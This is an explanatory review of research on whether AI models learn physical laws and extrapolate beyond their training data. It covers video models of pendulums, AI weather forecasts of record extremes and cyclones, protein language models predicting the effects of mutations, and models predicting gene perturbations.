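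The experiments tested three effects, called tiers, each of which requires a more accurate description of the motion than the last. The table gives the size of each effect in the training clips relative to the swing, measured by squared displacement.

| Tier | Effect | Size in training | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resonance | The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency | 100% | 6 of 6 |
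| 2. Arc | The lamp rises at both ends of its swing, because its rod is rigid | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3. Softening | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

The third effect arises because gravity pulls a pendulum back slightly less strongly at wide angles than simple proportion would imply. If T₀ is the time taken by a very small swing, the time taken by a swing that reaches an angle θ is approximately

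T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

with θ in radians. At 5 degrees, the lengthening is just 0.05%. Only 1% of the two-second training segments included swings beyond 45 degrees, and these accounted for most of the evidence for softening.

To test whether the models predicted how swing time changes with angle, Li and colleagues showed each one two seconds of true motion, then released the lamp from a chosen angle with the ceiling still. They scored the change in swing time so that 0 meant no change with angle and 1 meant exactly the right change. The five successful models had median scores between 0.60 and 1.32. A model might have copied the timing of the opening two seconds, so the researchers replaced these with an artificial swing whose timing did not depend on its width. The scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

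The softening was faint in the training clips. Every swing obeyed the full law, and the wide ones departed measurably from the simpler law, in which swing time never changes. A model could therefore lower its loss slightly by getting the softening right. If Li and colleagues had generated the clips from the simpler law, the clips would have contained no softening, and a model that made wide swings take longer would have increased its loss.

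This result does not seem to have required the models' earlier training on other video. Two models trained from scratch on the lamp clips also reproduced the softening after two seconds of true motion. On clips like those in training, their error was about half that of Wan, the most accurate of the six adapted models. But they failed in unfamiliar situations. When the scene contained three hanging objects, the two models merged them into one central object, as in every training clip, whereas all six adapted models kept the objects separate.

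Li and colleagues also looked for the copying that Kang and colleagues had reported. A pendulum's effective length determines its natural swing time, and the lengths in training ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. For objects with lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, three of the six models always produced swing times that corresponded to lengths outside the trained range, on the correct side. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. These models extrapolated, but only a short distance beyond the training range. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the fastest balls moved 50% faster than any in training, and the models had no earlier training.

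Some failures remained. When the models received a single frame instead of two seconds of motion, only Wan reproduced the softening, and two of the others left a lamp released at 60 degrees motionless in the air. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in working out the initial state, since a lamp released from rest at a wide angle never appeared in training. A version of Wan that also trained on rocking blocks produced only 31% of the true loss of speed when a block hits the floor. Impacts may be harder to learn than softening because they last only an instant, while softening acts throughout every swing.

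Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases. This is a looser standard than checking what force a model's predictions imply, as researchers have done with planetary orbits. Their experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of scale, because they did not systematically vary the size of one model or the number of clips, and the six models differed in design and earlier training as well as size.

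### Current video models

Today's leading video models were trained on far more varied footage than the models in these controlled experiments, but they still make frequent physical errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and melting. For each task, a model generated clips from an opening image and a description, and software measured quantities such as angles, swing times and water levels in those clips. Physical accuracy made up 85% of the score, and the rest depended on whether the clip was coherent and showed the required event. The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the worst, CogVideoX1.5-5B, scored 18.81. Simulated clips that obeyed the relevant laws scored 97.53 for physical accuracy, so measurement error was not the main reason for the models' low scores.

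Performance varied widely by task. All eight models scored above 93 for showing water settling at the same level in connected vessels. For a falling ball, the average score was 26.61, even though every clip was coherent, because the distance fallen did not increase correctly with time. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same, and Seedance 2.5 scored 95.61 on this task. If the ice contains a stone, the level should drop once the stone sinks, and all eight models scored zero for physical accuracy on that task. A model that always kept the water level constant would produce the correct level for plain ice but not for ice containing a stone.

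Visual quality is a poor guide to physical errors. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scenes with two moving objects, such as blocks of different mass sliding down identical slopes. The blocks should arrive together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls to 0.67 if one block takes twice as long as the other. No model's overall score exceeded 0.42, although all six scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. *PVBench* (2026) likewise reports that six current models preserve visible shapes and general paths of motion better than they obey the laws of mechanics and conservation.

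*Apple-π* (2026) tries to find where models go wrong. It prints quantities such as mass on the opening frame, then tests separately whether a model can reproduce them, select the right law and generate the motion. The best video model averaged 0.473 out of 1. Wan2.2 scored 0.645 for reproducing the quantities, 0.009 for the law and 0.149 for the motion. The law score may understate the model's ability, since it had to write out a formula inside a video.

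### Whether size predicts physical accuracy

Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether larger models do better. Thozhiyoor and colleagues compared two versions of Wan2.2, with 5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and two of Cosmos-2.5, with 2 billion and 14 billion. They concluded that greater size did not improve physical consistency, though two pairs of models are a small sample.

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite across 13 openly available models with 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's loss on 1,232 real clips played forwards and backwards. A higher loss on the reversed clip suggests that the model has learned which way events normally run. A second score measured whether this difference was more common for clips with an obvious cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, than for clips without one, such as a car cruising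 along a road. The models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with their number of parameters, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. People did better overall than any of the models.

These findings are compatible because the two tests require different knowledge. A model can learn from ordinary footage that broken vases do not reassemble themselves without learning exactly how long a block takes to slide down a slope. The 13 models also came from different developers and differed in training data and design. Newer models tended to rank higher, so something other than size may explain why the larger models did better.

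Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, removed most of these complications by training one family of models from scratch, with sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The models had to generate video of a small Rubik's Cube going through nine specified turns. The camera showed only three faces, so a model had to track coloured stickers that moved out of sight and later returned. The training clips fully determined the rules, and the test clips followed the same rules.

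After training on 1.5 million clips, the model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 70 million. But it showed all the cube's visible stickers correctly after only 3.67% of turns, compared with 41% for the smaller model. With much more training, the largest model reached 83.7%. Scale eventually helped, but someone comparing losses early in training would have chosen the less accurate model. Much of the loss depends on how the cube looks, so a model can lower its loss by drawing the cube better while still getting the stickers wrong.

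Small models could learn the rules themselves. When Guo and colleagues replaced the video with a list of sticker colours, two models with about 2.8 million parameters predicted all the visible stickers correctly after 20 turns, one in 94% of tests and the other in nearly 100%. The researchers then trained a video model with 20 million parameters to predict the sticker colours as well and to use those predictions when drawing each frame. This raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%, about that of an ordinary video model with 550 million parameters.

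## Weather beyond the historical record

Researchers can generate as many examples as they like in a simulator, but weather forecasters have detailed global records for only the past few decades. Building a larger model does not add years to that record, which lacks some physically possible storms. Record-breaking weather is therefore a practical test of how AI models handle events stronger than those in their training data.

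### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that these equations work the same way whether or not the weather breaks a historical record.

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past states of the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the network receives the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict the state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each output back in as the next input. The training data usually cover about 40 years and come from a reanalysis such as ERA5, which combines past observations with a physics-based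 model to estimate the weather everywhere on Earth.

AI models use far less computation per forecast than the leading physics-based models and now match or beat them on many standard measures, but those measures mostly reflect ordinary weather.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from the training data. Meteorologists grade tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, from category 1 to 5. Category 3 begins at sustained winds of 178 km/h and category 5 at 252 km/h.

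Sun and colleagues trained five versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and another left out all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. Others lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the models on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

All versions of the model forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without any cyclones above category 2 could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, even though it had many weaker cyclones to learn from. Versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms, even in that basin. This is encouraging because the model's inputs include location, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

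The video models of Kang and colleagues failed in a similar way, as they did not extrapolate from slow balls to fast ones. A forecasting centre that compared these versions only on overall accuracy would not have known that one of them could not predict the most dangerous storms.

### The Dubai storm

In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on a 100-by-100 km area around Dubai. The 12-hour maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and three other researchers, estimates that a day this wet occurs about once every 150 years. The storm caused five reported deaths and insured losses of about US$3 billion.

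The researchers compared forecasts from three AI models, GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi.

| Model | Days ahead | Peak 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 8 | Over 40 mm |
| GraphCast | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| AIFS | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 | About 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 | 44 mm |
| Actual rainfall in ERA5 | – | 60 mm |

Five days ahead, all three models predicted the storm's timing to within 12 hours. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the storm well.

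GraphCast and AIFS could have succeeded by extrapolation from weaker storms around Dubai or by translocation from equally strong storms elsewhere. Translocation was possible because the storm was a regional gray swan, meaning that it was unprecedented in Dubai but the training data included similar storms at least as strong elsewhere. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event in the training data. Dubai's rain came from an extratropical cyclone, a common type of storm outside the tropics. The wettest one in the training data in the same latitude band brought 126 mm in 12 hours.

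The storm's ingredients were also less unusual than its rainfall. The northward wind and the humidity were each within the range ERA5 records around Dubai. The amount of moisture they carried northward together was new there, but this too had happened in other regions.

To find out whether the models could draw on distant information, the researchers calculated their receptive fields, the parts of the input map that can influence the prediction at one point. They worked backwards through each network from the predicted rainfall in Dubai and measured how strongly each input affected it. GraphCast's receptive field reached around the globe, and AIFS's covered a wide band of latitudes. Distant weather can therefore affect a forecast for Dubai, but this does not show that the models learned anything about Dubai from storms elsewhere. Translocation may also depend on the networks' use of many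 of the same parameters for every location.

A second experiment tested translocation more directly. The researchers capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in all the similar storms outside the Dubai area, left Dubai's own records unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. The predicted peak fell to slightly above 30 mm, whereas it should have stayed the same if the model had been extrapolating from local storms. The model still predicted the storm's winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed across 72 test dates.

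This is strong evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model could not extrapolate. The altered data contained false examples in which a lot of moisture arrived but the rain stopped at 30 mm, and these could have taught the model a limit it would not otherwise have learned. Removing the storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive for a model like GraphCast.

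GraphCast also underestimated storms well within its training range. The researchers selected five recent extratropical cyclones that each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

One reason is that such storms are rare in the training data, and another is that neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. The usual error measures make this worse because they penalise a slightly misplaced downpour twice, once for the rain that did not come and again for the rain that the model missed, so a smoother forecast can score better. FuXi's results suggest that smoothing was its main problem in Dubai. A day ahead, it predicted more rain than had ever fallen there in its training data, so the local maximum was not a hard limit on its forecasts.

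### Records and forecasts of the average

The Dubai study covers one storm in detail. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in their 2026 study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. The AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers interpreted this as a structural limit on extrapolation.

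Several replies in October 2026 disputed that interpretation. They argued that the three AI models are deterministic, meaning each gives a single value, and that their training rewards a value near the average of the possible outcomes. HRES also gives a single value, but it comes from simulating one way the weather could develop.

Suppose, for example, that given everything a forecaster could know, the temperature in five days is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The local record is 41°C. The ideal forecast of the average is 40°C.

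| Cases included in the score | Average outcome | Average error of the 40°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40°C | 0 |
| Record broken | 43°C | 3 degrees too low |
| Record broken by more than 2 degrees | 44°C | 4 degrees too low |

The forecast is the same in every row and is the best possible forecast of the average. The error appears because the score leaves out the cooler outcomes, and it grows as the selection becomes stricter. Scoring only the extremes that occurred rewards forecasters for exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who always predicted 43°C would have an average error of zero on record days but would be 3 degrees too high overall.

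Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that growing underestimation does not by itself show a failure to extrapolate. However, their argument applies to any forecast made without knowledge of the outcome, including a physics-based simulation, so it explains why errors grow with the margin but not why HRES had smaller errors than the AI models. HRES might lean towards extremes or have better information, or the AI models might smooth their forecasts more than an ideal average would.

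*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the disputed study, also co-wrote this one. The paper finds that HRES predicted 1.52 times as many heat records in 2022 as occurred, so it did lean towards extremes. It missed 47% of the heat records, and 65% of its predicted records were false alarms. Aurora, an AI model, missed 73%, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. For cold and wind, HRES predicted about the right number of records, so a general tendency to exaggerate cannot explain its advantage there. The AI models predicted far too few and missed at least 90% of wind records.

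Which model performed best depended on the score. HRES usually had the lowest error when Biegert and colleagues counted only the records that occurred, but at longer lead times it did worse than every AI model on a score that also counted false alarms. That second score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When the researchers separated the information in each forecast from its tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, they found roughly similar information in all the models.

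An earlier study by some of the same researchers was more favourable to AI. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including for record-breaking events. The method fits the probabilities to the test data, so it measures a model's potential rather than what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

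### Forecasts that give probabilities

The average of the possible outcomes may be below the record even when the chance of breaking it is substantial. A model can avoid this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 40% chance of breaking it.

Researchers judge such forecasts with proper scores, which give forecasters their best expected result when they state the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the temperature example, the chance of a record is 40%. A forecaster who gives that figure will average 0.24, and one who always gives 100% will average 0.60. If researchers score only the days that set records,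 the exaggerated forecast gets a perfect 0 and the correct one gets 0.36.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with between 9% and 21% for the AI ensembles.

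Part of that gap came from easily corrected errors. After a standard statistical adjustment based on past forecasts, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records in this way. Its Brier score also improved but remained worse than the AI ensembles' scores.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, again for 2022. They used a proper score to evaluate only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, and they included days when no record fell. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

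Results for wind were less consistent. For forecasts two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, while GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast, was 29% worse. The researchers also raised the threshold to two standard deviations of normal year-to-year variation at each location beyond the old record. At that threshold, two of the three better models were slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble for forecasts ten days ahead.

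These scores improve when a model avoids false alarms as well as when it predicts the records that happen. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell. At the higher threshold, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records 8.3 times as often as they occurred, which made it easier to beat. Only 28 cases in the data passed that threshold. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on a warning, but they are weak evidence that a model can predict an unprecedented event. The results for cold are better evidence, because all four AI ensembles also did better on the most extreme records that occurred.

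### The choice of reference data

Nobody measures the temperature at every point on Earth, so these comparisons need an estimate of what the weather was. Many studies use ERA5, while others use ECMWF's operational analysis, which supplies the starting conditions for HRES. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

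Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single-value forecasts for 2020 and changed only the data they used to calculate the errors. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error two days ahead, in degrees Celsius for heat and metres per second for wind. Each column covers only cases where ERA5 showed a record.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
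|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES was the worst of the four models at predicting heat when scored against ERA5, but the best when scored against the operational analysis. The same reversal occurred across all weather, so it reflects a general difference between the two data sets more than any particular difficulty with extremes. HRES had the lowest error for wind against both data sets. The deficit that Zhang and colleagues reported is therefore more robust for the strength of record winds than for heat.

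Weather stations offer a partial check, although both data sets also use their measurements. Wessel and colleagues tested the forecasts against records at 5,778 stations and found that WeatherNext 2 still had a better Brier score than the physics-based ensemble, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Both AI ensembles missed more records at the stations than in the operational analysis. About half the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with just over 60% for the physics-based ensemble.

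### Why a local record is a weak test of extrapolation

The replies show that current AI ensembles can predict many local records, especially for heat, at least as well as the physics-based ensemble. But a local record can arise from mechanisms that are present in the training data. Although a temperature of 40°C was new for parts of Britain in 2022, a model trained on global data had learned from many hotter days elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that their local records may resemble conditions from other places, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Neither study contradicts the cyclone experiment, in which the training data contained no strong storms from anywhere.

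Recent progress in cyclone forecasting is consistent with this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI ensemble trained on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database is only about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global data, but it records peak winds that the global data smooth out.

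The model's average error in a cyclone's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its wind speed forecasts were also better than those of HAFS, a specialised high-resolution physics-based model, with an error 3.75 knots smaller at three days. Alet and colleagues say that this challenges the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The results do challenge that view for storms like those in the database. The improvement came partly from giving the model better examples of strong storms, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed such examples. Where the historical record contains no example, researchers may be able to make one, as Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did in *Gray Swan Factory* by altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes.

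Models without this extra training still tend to make cyclones too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, but it underestimated peak winds. Even so, it reproduced well the tendency for stronger winds to accompany lower central pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the operational analysis.

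The study also gives a rough indication of how much model size matters. GenCast, which has about 57 million parameters, forecast locations better than the 711-million-parameter FourCastNet 3 in 62% of cyclones from 2021 to 2023. FourCastNet 3 had the smaller error in peak winds for roughly the first six days. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the two models differ in design and GenCast uses much more computation per forecast.

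### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly effect

A model could forecast well and still misrepresent how the atmosphere behaves. Hassanzadeh and colleagues investigate one case, the butterfly effect. In the atmosphere, small disturbances affect larger ones, so errors also spread from small scales to larger ones. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so improving the measurements gives less and less extra forecasting time. Physics-based models reproduce this. In standard AI weather models, small errors grow at the same slower rate whatever their initial size. These models are still chaotic, but they lack the rapid early growth that limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

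The researchers also trained networks to predict the previous day's weather from the current day's. One such network remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing remove differences between states, and tiny errors grow explosively when physics-based equations are run backwards.

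Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both anomalies to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested this with the Lorenz 96 system, equations that imitate some features of the atmosphere. Their version has 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different selections of the data. When the data contained only the slow variables at widely spaced times, the networks behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, ran backwards successfully and had no butterfly effect. When the data contained all the variables at every time step, errors grew rapidly and the backward predictions failed, as they should, but the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

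The official Pangu-Weather models, four separate networks trained to predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead, show a similar trade-off. When the researchers ran each network repeatedly, the 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days, but error growth in the 1-hour version was much closer to that of a physics-based model. Some of the lost skill may instead come from the network's own errors, which have more chances to build up over the 216 one-hour steps of a nine-day forecast than over nine daily ones.

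Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that a network can learn the average effect of small processes on large ones without representing the small processes, and that this gives it most of the benefit for large-scale weather while avoiding the rapid growth of small errors. This may help explain why 40 years of data are enough, when an earlier estimate put the requirement at about 10³⁰ years. Translocation also helps, because a model can apply what it learns from a storm in one place to many others.

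In this case, leaving a mechanism out of the training data made the usual forecasts more accurate. A centre that selected models by their accuracy over the next week would tend to pick one without the butterfly effect. The omission could matter more for long-term climate simulations and for ensembles that rely on realistic error growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether it also contributes to the failures on gray swans. More varied training data have not restored the effect so far, as it is missing from Aurora, a foundation model trained on several kinds of weather data. It is also missing from NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with equations of motion.

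## Proteins and cells

AI weather models train on the quantities they later forecast, such as temperature and wind. In biology, researchers often want a model to predict something that its training data never recorded. For example, they may use a model trained on natural proteins to predict the effect of a mutation, or a model trained on undisturbed cells to predict the effect of switching off a gene.

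### How a protein model scores a mutation

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Protein language models learn from natural chains much as other language models learn from text. In the most common method, software hides some of the amino acids in a chain, and the model gives a probability to each of the 20 kinds for each gap.

The chains come with no description of what each protein does. But a mutation that ruins an important protein tends to die out, because organisms that carry it leave fewer offspring. If an amino acid rarely appears at some position, that may be because it does harm there.

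Researchers therefore score a mutation by comparing the probability of the new amino acid with that of the normal one:

score = ln(p_new / p_normal)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to the normal amino acid at some position, 0.30 to a second and 0.03 to a third. Replacing the normal amino acid with the second scores ln(0.30/0.60) = −0.69, and replacing it with the third scores ln(0.03/0.60) = −3.00. A score near zero implies that the mutation does little, so the model ranks the third as more harmful.

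The standard benchmark for these scores is *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), it covers 217 experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured a property such as stability or activity. Researchers calculate the rank correlation between a model's scores and the measurements for each experiment, then average the correlations. A model that ranked each experiment's mutants in the right order would score 1.

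### Larger protein models

Loss falls as protein models grow, but their scores on the ProteinGym benchmark stop rising. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of the ESM2 model, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 ProteinGym experiments. The version with 650 million parameters outperformed those with 3 billion and 15 billion. According to a summary by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026), Notin found the same pattern in several families of models, with performance levelling off after 1 billion parameters and declining after 5 billion.

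Small models can also be competitive. In *No Generation without Representation*, Eris (2026) trained a model with 309 million parameters that averaged 0.390, about as good as some models that used 50 to 200 times as much computation. *From Words to Amino Acids* suggests that larger protein models use their extra capacity inefficiently, because some layers do much of the useful calculation and the others only refine the result.

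The version of ESM2 with 150 million parameters predicted the effects of mutations in PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent tumours, better than the smallest and largest versions did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the mutations' effects on cell growth and 0.46 with their effects on stability, while the smallest and largest versions were both below 0.3 on each. The smallest version gave nearly every mutation a score close to zero and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores, although only about 20% of the mutations tested in laboratories were harmful.

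A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 0.05, so every mutation scores ln(0.05/0.05) = 0. An overconfident model might give 0.981 to the normal amino acid and 0.001 to each of the other 19, so every mutation scores ln(0.001/0.981) = −6.89. The second model's loss is 0.02, compared with 3.00 for the first, but neither can rank the mutations because each gives them all the same score.

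Hou and colleagues found that ESM2 did best on proteins for which its average loss was about 1.2, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.3 for the normal amino acid. Near that level, all six versions did about equally well. Larger versions did worse overall because they gave many proteins much higher probabilities. Viral proteins were an exception because they are scarce in the training data, so even large models do not become overconfident about them. Other researchers have found that larger models predict mutations in viral proteins better.

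Overconfidence mainly affected comparisons between positions in a protein. When Hou and colleagues compared the 19 possible replacements at a single position, predictions improved steadily as the probability of the normal amino acid rose. But all the models were weak at this task, and none averaged above 0.3.

### Why a likely sequence is not always a functional one

The probability a protein language model gives an amino acid depends on more than whether the protein works. Related species share many amino acids simply because they inherited them from a common ancestor, and others might have worked just as well. Biologists have also sequenced some organisms far more than others. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* summarises a study of this bias. After the researchers controlled for protein type, species still explained 26% to 69% of the variation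 in likelihood, depending on the model.

The way mutations arise also affects a model's predictions. Three letters of DNA encode each amino acid, and replacing one amino acid with another can require changing one, two or three letters. Changes to several letters at once are rare, whether or not the resulting protein would work. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* examined this effect in AbLang2, a model trained on antibodies. For one antibody, the median probability AbLang2 assigned was almost a hundred times lower for amino acids that required several letter changes than for those that required one.

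A model lowers its loss by learning all of these patterns, and nothing in its training separates them from the effects of function. Chance also affects its predictions. Hou and colleagues compared five models with the same design and training data but different random elements in their training. For the protein Mafg, one model gave the correct amino acids a typical probability of about a third, and another gave them a tenth.

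Researchers disagree about why the largest models do worse. Weinstein and colleagues attributed the decline to larger models' more accurate estimates of how common each sequence is in nature. Hou and colleagues reply that these estimates are often inaccurate. As a reference, they used EVE, which trains a separate model on each protein's relatives. In 69 experiments, the largest ESM2 model's probabilities agreed closely with EVE's, and the ESM2 model's average correlation with the measured effects was 0.47. In 34 experiments where the two agreed poorly, the correlation averaged 0.23.

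### Adding related sequences and structure

If a general model predicts poorly because it no longer retains information about a protein's relatives, giving it their sequences at prediction time should help. Even counting how often each amino acid appears at the same position in related proteins gives an average correlation of 0.36 on the 154 experiments. EVE, which also learns how positions depend on one another, reaches 0.41.

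Newer models combine this information with general training. *E1* takes related sequences as extra input, and Air Street Press' *How Profluent’s E1 brings retrieval augmentation to biology* reports an average correlation of 0.477 for the 600-million-parameter version. E1 also improved between 150 million and 600 million parameters, which is some evidence that scale helps, although earlier models levelled off only above 600 million parameters.

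A protein's three-dimensional structure adds information about what a mutation is likely to do, because mutations deep inside a folded protein tend to destabilise it, while those on the surface often do little. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* describes PoET-2, a model that can use both structure and related sequences and that set a new record for predicting the effects of mutations. Notin found that even very simple methods that combine these two sources outperform models with billions of parameters.

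Adding sequences to the training set has had less consistent effects. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* reports tests of models trained on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions improved overall but not every year, and the benefit showed no sign of having run out.

Protein sequences contain some information about how mutations affect function, because natural selection has left traces of those effects. These traces are hard to isolate because ancestry, uneven sampling and the mutation process leave similar ones. Larger models have improved predictions only up to a point, except on poorly sampled proteins, while adding related sequences and structures has improved predictions in models of modest size.

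### Why switching off a gene is an intervention

Nearly all the cells in a body contain the same genes, but a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes at once by counting RNA molecules. Foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer trained on tens of millions of these readings, mostly from cells that nobody had altered.

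Drug developers want to know what happens when they change a gene's activity. If two genes, A and B, are always active together, the effect of switching off A depends on the reason they are active together.

| Arrangement | Undisturbed cells | After switching off A |
|---|---|---|
| A activates B | A and B active together | B becomes less active |
| B activates A | A and B active together | B does not change |
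| A third gene activates both | A and B active together | B does not change |

Readings from undisturbed cells can be identical in all three cases, so collecting more of them may not help. The causal hierarchy theorem describes this gap between observation and intervention. To close it, biologists use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to weaken or strengthen a chosen gene and then measure all the others. They call this deliberate change a perturbation.

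### The dispute over simple baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. The first test used data from an earlier experiment on leukaemia cells, which had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs together. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

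The main baseline adds the two separate effects. If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in undisturbed cells, 3.0 after change A and 2.5 after change B, the baseline predicts 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5 after both. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. The researchers found a surprising combined effect in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, and no model detected these cases better than a baseline that always predicted no change from undisturbed cells.

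The next test was to predict the effects of weakening genes that had not been perturbed in training. One baseline always gave the average result from the training perturbations. Another was a linear model, which predicts the activity of gene i after perturbation j as

y_ij = b_i + g_i W p_j

Here b_i is the gene's average activity across the training perturbations. The terms g_i and p_j are short lists of numbers that describe the gene and the perturbation, and W is a table of weights fitted to the data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

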